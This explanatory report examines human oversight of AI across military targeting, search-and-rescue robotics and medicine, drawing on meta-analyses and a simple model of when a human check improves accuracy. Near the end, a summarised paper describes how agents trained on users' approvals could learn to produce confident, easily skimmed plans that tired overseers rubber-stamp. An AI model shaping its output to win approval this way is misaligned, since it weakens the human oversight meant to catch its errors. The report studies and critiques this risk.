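The law of war applies regardless of what software an army uses. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians and may not launch an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also requires them to do "everything feasible" to verify that a target is military. The United States and Israel have not ratified the protocol, but both accept a duty to take feasible precautions. No treaty specifically requires human approval of each target, so the legal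 question is whether the people involved did enough to verify that the target was military.

An honest mistake is not automatically a violation. The Asser Institute stresses that this depends on the circumstances, which in Minab included a school visible in satellite images. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. AI may strengthen such arguments, because a military will find it harder to claim that checking was not feasible if software can compare old and new images in minutes.

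### More targets or more checking

Critics of AI targeting argue that human approval can become a formality when the systems produce many targets quickly. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that militaries use these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible (*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026). He thinks leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

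Supporters reply that AI gives people better information and more time to think. CSIS quotes Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, who said that staff used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. CSIS believes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but it cites no measured error rates.

Under Cukor's estimate, both sides could be right. Suppose a team used to spend two hours on each target, including 3.6 minutes of analysis. If software did all the collecting, the team could handle ten times as many targets and still have 12 minutes to analyse each one. Beyond about 33 times as many targets, it would have less time to analyse each one than before, and at 50 times as many it would have only 2.4 minutes. Officials have credited computer vision with a tenfold increase in targeting speed and language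 models with a further fivefold increase, which together would make it 50 times as fast.

These numbers are too rough to show that Maven's users have passed the break-even point, and longer analysis would not help if the data were ten years old. But the numbers do show that the benefit for civilians depends on how commanders use the time they save. The supporters' argument is strongest when a military limits the number of targets to what its staff can properly check. Militaries could test how well their staff check targets by secretly adding known civilian sites to the list of proposed targets and counting how many the staff reject.

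### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Companies can also try to limit how armies use their AI. When Anthropic renegotiated its contract with the Pentagon, it refused to allow "any lawful use" of Claude and insisted on keeping its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. According to CSIS, the Pentagon then labelled the company a "Supply Chain Risk", a label that requires military suppliers to remove Claude from products they use in Pentagon work. President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months.

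In August 2026, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation of Anthropic under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But in September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, agreeing that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported.

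Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons would not prevent hurried approval of targets that AI proposes, because a person still approves each one.

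## Robots and drones in search and rescue

Like the military staff who use Maven, rescuers have to find a few important things in a large area. Drones can photograph a mountainside in hours, and robots can enter a mine that is too dangerous for people. But someone still has to decide where to send the machines and which of their reports to follow up, usually with little time and a poor connection.

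### What sets rescue work apart

Rescue teams often form on the day they are needed, while hospitals and airlines can train the same people on the same equipment for years. After Hurricane Helene struck Florida in September 2024, a state drone crew flew the missions, researchers from Texas A&M University ran the AI remotely, and emergency managers received the results.

Disasters also damage phone networks, collapsed buildings have no reliable maps, and people get exhausted. Managers often see drone images a day or more after a crew collects them, partly because transmission is slow and people have to sleep.

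Mott and Williams (2023) interviewed search-dog handlers on wilderness search teams and found that uncertainty, training, team dynamics and cost all affect whether a robot would be useful. A hospital can spread the cost of software over thousands of patients, but a mountain rescue team may need a robot only a few times a year and get little practice with it.

### The Subterranean Challenge

DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, spent three years and $82 million on a competition for robots that search underground. The final took place in a Kentucky cavern in September 2021, on a course that combined tunnels, caves and a mock subway station. Tranzatto, Dharmadhikari and colleagues (2022), in *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge*, describe the rules:

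- Each team had 60 minutes to find 40 objects, including backpacks, phones, gas leaks and mannequins that stood in for survivors.
- Only one person, the human supervisor, could communicate with the robots on the course.
- A report earned a point if it named the right type of object and placed it within 5 metres of its true position.
- A team could submit only 45 reports, which discouraged guessing.

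CERBERUS and the Australian team CSIRO Data61 each scored 23 points, missing 17 of the 40 objects. CERBERUS won because it scored its last point earlier, with a little over a minute left. MARBLE scored 18, Explorer 17, CoSTAR 13 and CTU-CRAS-NORLAB 7. Coordinated Robotics and Robotika scored 2 each.

### When a robot lost contact

Radio signals fade quickly underground, so teams had to plan for robots that lost contact. CERBERUS relied mainly on four walking robots. By default, a robot that lost contact went back along its own path until it reconnected. The supervisor could also let it explore alone for a set time, which ranged from 5 to 13 minutes in the final. It then had about as long again to return, so it could be away for up to 26 minutes. The robot stored its finds and sent them once it was back in range.

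This plan assumed that the way back would stay open. DARPA had built moving obstacles into the course, and two CERBERUS robots got stuck behind them while trying to retrace their steps. Only the supervisor could cancel a robot's return. He did this for the robot that was in range and sent it elsewhere. The other was out of range and stayed stuck for the rest of the hour, and the supervisor did not realise that it still worked. A real mine could also collapse behind a robot, so robots that work out of contact have to be able to give up on a blocked route by themselves.

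CERBERUS could have kept more of its robots in contact. Two of them carried a total of eight small radio relays to drop along the way, but the supervisor used only three. Tranzatto and colleagues explain that he was too busy to work out where to put the relays, and that they seemed less necessary because the robots could explore alone.

### How the supervisor checked reports

Software on each CERBERUS robot searched the camera images for objects, while other sensors picked up phone signals and carbon dioxide. When confidence in a detection was high enough, the software sent the supervisor a report with a position and, for objects detected on camera, a picture. He could accept the report, reject it or correct the label before deciding whether to submit it to DARPA. He corrected the labels of two objects that went on to score, and found another himself by watching a robot's video.

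An overly sensitive gas alarm disrupted this process. The engineers had set it to go off at 1,500 parts per million of carbon dioxide, half the level DARPA had specified, to detect leaks from further away. They relied on the supervisor to sort through the results. Between minutes 10 and 15, one robot sent 30 gas reports, adding to the queue of finds the supervisor had to check. He scored no points between minutes 15 and 33, when he was also directing the other robots.

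The low threshold made the robots less likely to miss a gas leak, but it delayed every other kind of find. In a real search, a report of a survivor could wait behind the gas reports.

### How far one person limited the teams

A person supervising several robots can be overwhelmed when many need attention at once, as Waymo's remote staff were during the San Francisco blackout. An analysis of the DARPA final, quoted in *Modular, Resilient, and Scalable System Design Approaches* (2024), concluded that "the human teammate is often the critical performance limiter". *NeBula* (2021), which describes CoSTAR's system before the final, also identifies the supervisor's workload as a bottleneck. CoSTAR developed a software assistant to take over some of the supervisor's tasks.

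CoSTAR sent eight robots into the final and came fifth. *An Addendum to NeBula* (2025) attributes the team's problems to device failures and to COVID-19 restrictions that had kept it away from its laboratory and robots, so the result does not show that eight robots were too many for one person.

MARBLE's results allow a more precise answer, because *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023) accounts for all 40 objects:

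| What happened | Objects |
|---|---|
| A robot reported the object and the supervisor submitted the report | 11 |
| A robot reported it and the supervisor corrected the position | 2 |
| The software missed it, but the supervisor saw it in a robot's video | 5 |
| The team reported it, but too far from its true position | 1 |
| The software missed it, and so did the supervisor, who was too busy | 3 |
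| The software missed it while the robot was out of contact | 3 |
| No robot came near it | 15 |

MARBLE missed three objects as a direct result of the supervisor's workload, and its robots could not reach another 15 because of narrow passages, slippery rock and stairs. The supervisor contributed to seven of the team's 18 points by correcting positions and spotting objects that the software had missed. The supervisor also manually drove one robot through fog and another through a narrow passage, which took 14 minutes in total and led to eight finds. Meanwhile, the other robots could explore by themselves.

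Having a supervisor therefore helped the MARBLE team more than it limited them. However, the team had sent in only four robots so that one person could keep track of them, and a larger fleet might have reached more of the course.

*Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) also suggests that a supervisor is useful. In each of 12 half-hour missions, CSIRO's robots searched an outdoor course for 16 hidden objects. An operator could direct the robots in six of the missions. In the other six, the robots explored by themselves and the operator only confirmed their finds.

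| | Operator directs | Robots explore alone |
|---|---|---|
| Objects found | 90 of 96 | 81 of 96 |
| Area covered | 17,714 m² | 15,937 m² |
| Average time before the operator looked at a new find | 1 min 43 s | 1 min 8 s |

Operators mostly told the robots which areas to explore first and spent little time steering them by hand. In routine conditions, scores were similar with and without this direction, but in one pair of missions an obstacle stopped the robots when they explored alone, and an operator got them past it in the directed mission. Directing the robots was also more demanding, which may explain why operators were slower to look at new finds. But they always did the directed mission first and then repeated the same course, so familiarity may also have made them faster the second time.

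The experiment had only two operators, each with about 100 hours of practice. CERBERUS prepared for the final with 86 days of field tests in four countries. A rescue crew that receives a robot on the day of a disaster has had no such preparation, so it would probably get worse results.

### Damage maps after two hurricanes

After disasters, drones collect more images than people can look at. Drone crews at recent disasters delivered between 47 and 369 gigabytes a day, according to *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (Manzini, Perali and Murphy, 2025; "sUAS" are small drones). Their team built what they describe as the first AI system to assess building damage from drone images during a real disaster response. Emergency managers use such assessments to decide where to send help.

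The system was used for Hurricane Debby in August 2024 and for Helene a month later. It worked in four steps:

1. A drone photographed the area, and mapping software joined the photographs into one large image.
2. The researchers laid the outlines of buildings from an existing database over the image.
3. A model assigned each building to one of five damage classes.
4. The researchers checked the results by hand before sending them to emergency managers.

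The model processed three of these large images, one from Debby and two from Helene, with about 3.6 billion pixels in total. It labelled 415 buildings in 18 minutes.

The researchers had tested the model on 4,092 buildings from four disasters that were not in its training data. It achieved a macro F1 score of 0.554 out of a possible 1. The F1 score for each damage class combines the share of the model's labels for that class that were correct with the share of buildings in the class that it found, and the macro score is the average over the five classes. The model did much better than random labels, which scored 0.175, but it still made many mistakes. The researchers did not measure its accuracy at the two hurricanes.

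### Why 18 minutes of computing took a day

The model's speed made little difference to how quickly emergency managers got results, because the drone images took so long to reach it. Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Research Directions*, report that about a day passed between hearing that a crew had collected images and being able to process them. The crews' wireless links were weak, and they needed them for more urgent tasks. In one case, someone carried the images to the managers by hand, and the model could not process them until the drone crews had left.

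In Dekle Beach, an attempt to save time caused another failure. The drone crew shrank its image so that managers would receive it sooner. People can still recognise a collapsed house in a coarse picture, but the model had been trained on much sharper images. The researchers judged the model's results invalid and did not send them out. When they later ran the model on the full-size image, 82.6% of the buildings got a different label.

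The building outlines also did not line up with the image, and correcting them by hand changed 39.1% of the labels in Dekle Beach. These percentages measure how often two runs of the model disagreed, not how often either was wrong, because nobody compared the labels with the actual damage. Still, labels that change this much with file size or the position of an outline are a poor basis for sending help.

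A manager might not have noticed these problems from the model's output alone. Manzini and colleagues noticed them because they knew what images the model needed and checked its results. They accept that they can't do this at every disaster, and want future models to indicate when errors are likely.

Even correct results were hard to use at first. The researchers had sent map files that require special software, and the emergency centre's one mapping specialist was soon overloaded. For Hurricane Helene, the researchers also sent spreadsheets and PDFs with street addresses, which any manager could open.

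The 91 people from 57 agencies whom the researchers later trained to use the system also cared most about format. They wanted to know whether the results would fit into their existing work, and asked only one question about how the researchers had evaluated the model. Their lack of interest in the evaluation is understandable while experts check every label, but it would be risky if the experts stopped checking. Of the 21 people who answered a survey afterwards, nine expected to use the system in the 2025 hurricane season, eleven said maybe and one said no.

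The team also used a model to find blocked roads. According to *A Benchmark Dataset for Spatially Aligned Road Damage Assessment* (2025), it processed about three square miles in five minutes on a desktop computer that a drone crew could bring. Running models in the field would avoid sending the large images.

People in the field immediately inspected roads that the model marked as damaged but largely ignored the ones it marked as clear. A false alarm therefore led to a quick check, while a missed fallen tree could go unnoticed until a vehicle reached it. Developers can reduce this danger by making the model more sensitive, as long as people have time to check the extra alarms.

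### The missing climber on Monviso

Searching for a person is harder than assessing buildings because the software has no outlines to mark where it should look. A search in the Italian Alps shows what the software can do under good conditions. Nicola Ivaldo, a 64-year-old climber, disappeared on the 3,841-metre Monviso in September 2024. According to ExplorersWeb's *AI Solves the Mystery of Missing Italian Climber*, rescuers used clues from his phone to focus on 183 hectares of the north face, where steep ground and hanging glaciers made it too dangerous to search on foot.

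On 29 July 2025, drones took 2,600 photographs of the area in five hours. Software analysed them in one afternoon and picked out a cluster of red pixels, which turned out to be the helmet on Ivaldo's body. A person who spent 30 seconds on each photograph would have needed almost 22 hours.

The software saved people a lot of looking, but it depended on searchers who had already narrowed the search to one face of the mountain. The red helmet probably helped too, since it stood out against rock and ice. A single success can't show how often such software misses someone, and searches that find nothing get less attention.

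### One person in 10,000 images

Even accurate software produces mostly false leads when it searches thousands of images for one person. Robinson and colleagues explain that CSIRO had to accept many false alarms from its detectors to avoid missing objects in unfamiliar places. MARBLE's supervisor had to review 21 camera reports to score six objects, because ten reports were false and five were duplicates. That course contained 40 objects, whereas a wilderness search may be for only one person.

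Suppose a drone's photographs are divided into 10,000 tiles, one of which shows the missing person. The software flags that tile but also flags 1% of the other 9,999, so the rescuers have about 100 false leads and one real one. The software classifies 99% of the tiles correctly, but each flagged tile has only about a 1% chance of showing the person, because so few tiles do. Most sepsis alerts were false for the same reason.

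Now suppose that a ground team needs 45 minutes to reach and check each place.

| Leads the ground team has to check | Number | Time for one team |
|---|---|---|
| Every flagged tile | 101 | 76 hours |
| Those left after someone looks at the tiles on a screen and dismisses 80 | 21 | 16 hours |
| Those left after a local rescuer rules out 14 more | 7 | 5 hours |

The person at the screen can dismiss obvious mistakes, such as a red rock. The local rescuer knows things that the image doesn't show. For example, an orange patch may be a tent that has been there for years, or a ledge may be impossible to reach from the climber's planned route. The rescuer can therefore check the software's findings against independent information, which the Patriot crew lacked when they shot down the Tornado.

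Each check can also remove the right lead. If the software, the person at the screen and the local rescuer would each keep the right tile 90% of the time, it would pass all three checks only 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Missing people also sometimes go where nobody expects. Using local knowledge to decide which leads to check first is therefore safer than using it to delete the unlikely ones.

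### What rescuers need from an AI teammate

Research on human-AI teaming has only begun to examine rescue crews. *Working in a Heartbeat* (2025) discusses what to consider when adding AI teammates to search and rescue teams. Mott and Williams's interviews with dog handlers are useful because handlers already work with a partner that searches differently from a person and cannot explain what it has found. The handlers consider training important, which suggests that a rescue team needs to practice with a robot before an emergency as well as read its manual.

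More automation can also create problems for crews. In *Navigating Partial Automation in Firefighting with Drones*, Boonyard, Jouffrais and colleagues use field trials and interviews with Thai firefighters to examine the challenges of bringing partly autonomous drones into firefighting. *Using EAST to inform Systems Architecture Design* warns that adding image recognition to search drones could reduce the crew's situation awareness.

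Ahlskog and colleagues (2024) tested an interface for controlling several search drones and found that guidance from a heatmap, which uses colour to mark areas on a map, lowered mental workload and increased trust. Lower workload is a clear benefit, given what happened to the supervisors in Kentucky, but higher trust helps only if the heatmap is accurate.

*Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) describes an experiment in a testbed for urban search and rescue, in which people and a robot did structured exercises in learning to work together. The exercises could improve people's understanding of the robot but did not necessarily improve the team's performance.

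One possible reason is that understanding helps only if people can act on it. Even if CERBERUS's supervisor had known exactly why his robot was stuck behind an obstacle, he could not have freed it without a radio link. In Johnson and colleagues' terms, the robot would have been predictable but not directable. Exercises may also teach people things about a robot that don't affect the task, so a good test of training has to measure what the team finds and how quickly.

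AI can also advise a human team instead of searching. *Artificial Social Intelligence in Action* examines software advisers in simulated urban rescue missions. There is some evidence that such advisers improve team performance, but the way they gave advice and tried to motivate people also had negative effects. Advice that arrives while someone is busy can add to their workload.

### Whether these systems save lives

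There is very little evidence that AI has saved lives in search and rescue. The survivors in the Subterranean Challenge were mannequins, and the search on Monviso recovered a body about ten months after the climber disappeared. Finding a body this way matters to the family and spares rescuers a dangerous search, but it does not show that the software would find an injured person in time.

The hurricane deployments do not settle the question either. Manzini and colleagues estimate that processing images in the field could let managers make decisions at least a day earlier. But they describe this gain as theoretical and say they have not yet meaningfully measured the system's impact.

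Better evidence would be hard to collect, because disasters differ and rescuers would be reluctant to withhold a promising tool from half the victims. Exercises could supply some of it. Volunteers could hide in unfamiliar terrain while crews, randomly assigned to work with or without AI, search for them using the same drones and number of people. In real searches, crews could record when the software flagged each lead, when someone acted on it and what they found, including searches where the software missed the person.

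## Whether a person with AI does better than either alone

Few rescue crews have tested their AI in controlled trials, but researchers in other fields have run hundreds of experiments on people working with AI. Some measure augmentation, meaning that people do better with AI than without it. Fewer measure synergy, meaning that a person with AI does better than either the person or the AI alone. Synergy matters most when the AI could do the job by itself. The MASAI trial found augmentation in breast screening, but it could not test for synergy because a radiologist read every woman's images.

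### Pooled results

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, before most of today's AI existed. In October 2026 the same researchers published an update, *AutoAnalysis*, which covers only generative AI and uses AI agents to find the experiments, read them and extract the numbers.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
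|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| People with AI compared with people alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| People with AI compared with the better of person or AI | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

The numbers are averages of Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, −0.23 means people with AI scored 2.3 points lower than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better.

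Both analyses found that, on average, people did better with AI than without it, but the combination did not do better than the better of the two alone. The 2026 analysis's second finding is less certain because only 171 of its 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone, and the researchers checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage.

Results varied widely between experiments, largely depending on who was better alone. In the 2024 analysis, the combination beat both people alone and the AI alone when people were better than the AI (+0.46), and fell short of the AI when the AI was better (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, in which the AI was right 73% of the time on two tasks. People identified 81% of birds correctly alone and 90% with the AI. They judged only 55% of hotel reviews correctly as real or fake alone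 and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's 73%. People who are good at a task are probably also better at noticing when the AI is wrong.

The effect also depended on the type of task. Combining person and AI lowered performance when people chose between fixed options (−0.27) and raised it when they created something, such as a text or an image (+0.19). The gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two task types was statistically significant. In creative work, person and AI can each contribute a different part. *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* found, for example, that health professionals rated explanations about end-of-life care higher when doctors revised AI drafts than when either wrote alone. In a decision task, person and AI usually both answer the whole question, and the person picks one answer.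 Most of the critical work in hospitals, cockpits and command posts consists of such decisions.

A 2025 review by Liu and colleagues of 52 clinical studies also found that teams of doctors and AI did not outperform the AI alone, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). AI usually helped the clinicians, according to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, and teams did better when clinicians considered its output alongside their own assessment than when either passed finished work to the other. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that clinicians with a language model did not consistently beat the model alone.

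In one exception, *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) found that people working with the language model GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o, and a person who could correct it may have little to add to them.

### When a human check raises accuracy

Simple arithmetic shows why a better AI is harder to improve on. Suppose that an AI answers first and a person then accepts or changes the answer. Three probabilities determine how often the final answer is right:

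- *a* is the probability that the AI is right.
- *w* is the probability that the person changes a right answer to a wrong one.
- *c* is the probability that the person corrects a wrong answer.

The team is right if the AI was right and the person left the answer alone, or if the AI was wrong and the person corrected it:

Team accuracy = *a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

If an AI is right 90% of the time, and a person corrects half of its wrong answers but changes 10% of its right answers to wrong ones, then in 1,000 cases the person corrects 50 errors and introduces 90. The team is right 86% of the time, which is worse than the AI alone, even though the person is five times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to change a right one to a wrong one.

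The person improves accuracy only if (1 − *a*)*c* is greater than *aw*. With *a* = 0.9 and *c* = 0.5, *w* must be below 0.05 ÷ 0.9, or about 5.6%. The table shows how this limit shrinks as the AI improves, assuming the person still spoils 10% of right answers and corrects half of the wrong ones.

| AI alone | Errors corrected per 1,000 cases | Errors introduced per 1,000 cases | Team | Highest *w* at which the person does no harm |
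|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 150 | 70 | 78.0% | 21.4% |
| 80% | 100 | 80 | 82.0% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 50 | 90 | 86.0% | 5.6% |
| 95% | 25 | 95 | 88.0% | 2.6% |
| 99% | 5 | 99 | 89.6% | 0.5% |

As an AI becomes more accurate, a person checking its answers has fewer errors to correct and more right answers to change by mistake. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the person improves on its accuracy only if they are more than 99 times as likely to correct a given wrong answer as to change a given right one to a wrong one.

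In practice, people change their behaviour as the AI improves. Someone who learns to accept everything has a *w* and a *c* of zero, so the team is exactly as accurate as the AI. An update can also make the AI more accurate but the team worse. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments by Bansal and colleagues in which this happened because the update disrupted what users had learned about when the AI fails.

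The formula also treats all errors as equally bad, which is rarely true in critical work. If a missed error does ten times as much harm as a wrong override, the limit on *w* at 90% accuracy rises from 5.6% to about 56%. A person whose only power is to stop a missile launch or keep a taxi waiting at a school bus may therefore be worth having even if most interventions are unnecessary. This argument is weaker when stopping is also dangerous, such as when a real missile is approaching.

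### The argument for removing the person

In August 2026, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued in the medical journal JAMA that doctors should prepare to step back from some tasks. Their essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, says AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at taking a patient's history, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing treatment according to guidelines and managing chronic diseases. Once AI is consistently better at a task, they argue, a doctor who corrects the AI's work is likely to make it worse. They expect AI to be ready to work alone in some clinical workflows by 2030.

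The essay cites the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues and gives two reasons why doctors may not become better supervisors. First, in about three quarters of studies, people distrusted algorithmic advice and overrode it even after learning that it was more accurate, and highly trained experts did so most. This keeps *w* high in the formula. Second, doctors may lose skill as they rely on AI, which would lower *c*. There is a precedent in chess, where teams of people and computers once beat computers alone, but by 2017 the computers had overtaken even the best teams.

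The essay cites a 2023 trial in which people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. But Medical Economics notes that most of the essay's evidence comes from simulated cases. It also reports that one author runs a health AI company, Curai Health, and another has invested in Curai and OpenAI.

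The arithmetic supports the essay's reasoning only for tasks where AI is more accurate with the patients it will treat. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) cautions that results from written cases do not establish that AI is safe or effective in real care. Better performance on a task may not make patients healthier either. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji points to a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics, where AI support improved documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures. Because that trial tested clinicians with AI, it is more a warning about measuring the wrong thing than evidence against AI working alone.

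### Unusual cases and shared errors

One reply to Emanuel and his co-authors is that an AI can be excellent on average but poor on unusual cases. According to Medical Economics, some studies since 2024 have found that doctors match or outperform AI, including on cases with atypical features.

Suppose an AI is right about 98% of 950 ordinary patients and 50% of 50 unusual ones. Alone, it gets 956 of the 1,000 right. If a doctor checks every case, with *w* at 10% and *c* at 50% as before, the total falls to about 882. If the doctor checks only the 50 unusual cases, the total is 966, so in this example the doctor helps only when the two divide the work.

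*Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a similar proposal for radiology by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School. AI would read the cases it is confident about and clinicians would read the rest, seeing the AI's output only when they were unsure. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, experiments that split the work between person and AI also showed more synergy, though they may have differed in other ways. But somebody has to recognise the unusual cases, and an AI that is confidently wrong about a rare disease would keep the cases it should pass on.

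A second AI could do the checking instead of a person, but it may make the same mistakes as the first. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, had Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each sort 86 research papers twice, mostly from titles and abstracts. All four runs agreed on 53 papers, but for 17 of these (32%) their label differed from the one researchers gave after reading the full text. The models lacked the full texts, so this shows mainly that checkers with the same incomplete information can agree on a wrong answer.

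People can also share the AI's errors when they rely on the same information. The Patriot crew, for example, relied on the missing radio reply that had already caused the computer's error. Replacing an AI checker with a person helps most when the person has information the AI lacks, such as what a patient says in the examination room.

### Responsibility and patients' wishes

Another reason to keep a person is that somebody has to answer for mistakes. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* lists among AI's weaknesses that it "cannot bear responsibility". Current rules also assume a supervising human, and US health insurance has no category for care without a clinician, as epocrates points out.

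However, holding a doctor responsible doesn't make the doctor's check effective. Christopher Myers of Johns Hopkins University and two co-authors warn of "an immense, almost superhuman, burden" on doctors, who have to rely on AI to reduce errors but take the blame for misjudging when to overrule it, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025). The law could instead make hospitals or developers liable. Emanuel and two other authors have proposed licensing clinical AI much as doctors are licensed, Axios reports, though a licence would not settle who pays when the AI makes a mistake.

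Patients may also want a human doctor. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, told Axios he doubts that people with chest pain want a language model to treat them in an emergency room (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). He offered no survey, and patients might change their minds if the AI were clearly safer. Prasad, a commentator on the JAMA essay, adds that the human contact need not come from the specialists who provide it now. A nurse could sit with a cancer patient while AI chose the treatment. A patient's wish for company is therefore a weak reason to let a person overrule a diagnosis, but wanting a human to make the decision is a stronger reason, even if the decision is somewhat less accurate.

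### What studies of human-AI teams measured

Much of the research offers little evidence on teams of several people, although ambulances, cockpits and command posts depend on them. Shi and colleagues read 86 papers in full. Of the 74 whose titles and abstracts suggested direct evidence on people working with AI, 36 did not provide it. Some were theoretical, and others did not describe clearly enough how the people and AI worked together.

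In 27 of the 86 papers, the "team" was one person and one AI, yet about half of these still described results in terms such as teamwork or coordination. Only 20 papers specified who could see the AI's output. This matters because a warning that only one pilot sees cannot prompt the other to speak up. Shi and colleagues chose the papers for variety, so the proportions may not hold for the whole field.

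Kargarnovin and colleagues reviewed 104 experiments and other studies with human participants, published from 2015 to 2025. Games and entertainment accounted for 19% of the studies, aviation and the military for 12%, emergency response for 11%, healthcare for 9% and driving for 3%. Twenty-four studies focused mainly on performance and 15 on trust. The reviewers did not formally grade the studies' quality, so their counts show what researchers have examined but not how reliable the findings are.

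Medicine has more research of its own but a similar gap. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that most reported benefits, but they usually measured short-term task performance instead of patient outcomes.

### How supervising AI can weaken the supervisor

Short experiments also miss how the person changes over time. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" when people supervise AI agents, which are programs that carry out many steps by themselves, such as writing and running code. An agent repeatedly asks its user for permission, and the user gradually stops reading the requests. The user's skill also fades, as with Bainbridge's plant operators.

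Mitchell and colleagues add a danger that did not exist in the industrial plants Bainbridge wrote about. Developers may train agents on users' approvals. If tired users approve whatever looks confident and easy to skim, training could reward agents for producing such plans. Users would then be even less likely to check the plans carefully.

They recommend that developers let agents take harmless actions without asking, group related actions for review, and require users to record their own view before seeing the agent's. They also recommend that employers rotate supervisors, schedule practice without AI, and plant known errors to test whether people catch them. They acknowledge that these tests are a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could misuse them to rate staff.

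Mitchell and colleagues reject the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for people to judge, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorise as it works. Better explanations and logs may not solve the problem, because a tired supervisor may not read them.

The argument about fatigue is convincing and matches decades of research on automation. The evidence for lasting damage is weaker. Some of it comes from self-reports or from a study of brain activity during essay writing, which is a different task from supervision. The predicted training loop is plausible, but the paper does not test it. Emanuel and his co-authors also expect supervisors to lose skill, but they conclude that people should step back. Mitchell and colleagues instead want to redesign the work so that people can supervise properly.

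### From the laboratory to trained crews

Trained crews might do better than the pooled results suggest. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), Berger, Burton and colleagues re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis. In the typical study, participants had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether they were right, so they had little chance to learn when to trust the AI.

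Only 10 of the 74 papers included feedback, and their results tended to be better. Among experiments in which the AI explained its answers, the average was +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. Explanations may help mainly when people can find out which ones were wrong. But no experiment randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern.

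Many human-AI teams don't get quick feedback. A radiologist may not learn of a missed cancer for two years, and a Patriot crew may never fire at a real target. Pilots get much better feedback in simulators, where an instructor can immediately show them what they missed.

Other differences make real work harder than the experiments. In the bird and hotel review tasks, the AI was wrong in about one case in four, which gave people a reason to stay alert. Operators of systems that rarely fail have less reason to stay alert, and they may also be tired or short of time. Longer studies could show the net effect of these differences, but they are rare. *Robots in the moral loop* describes one in which 62 military cadets worked with a human or robot adviser for three months.

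The formula applies to any crew that checks an AI's answers, but *w* and *c* have to be measured in people doing that particular job. Waiting for natural errors would take too long. If the AI makes one error in 1,000 cases, a hospital would need about 50,000 cases to see how its staff handled 50 errors. Planting errors in a simulator would give an estimate much sooner, if they resemble the AI's real mistakes and are rare enough that nobody expects them.
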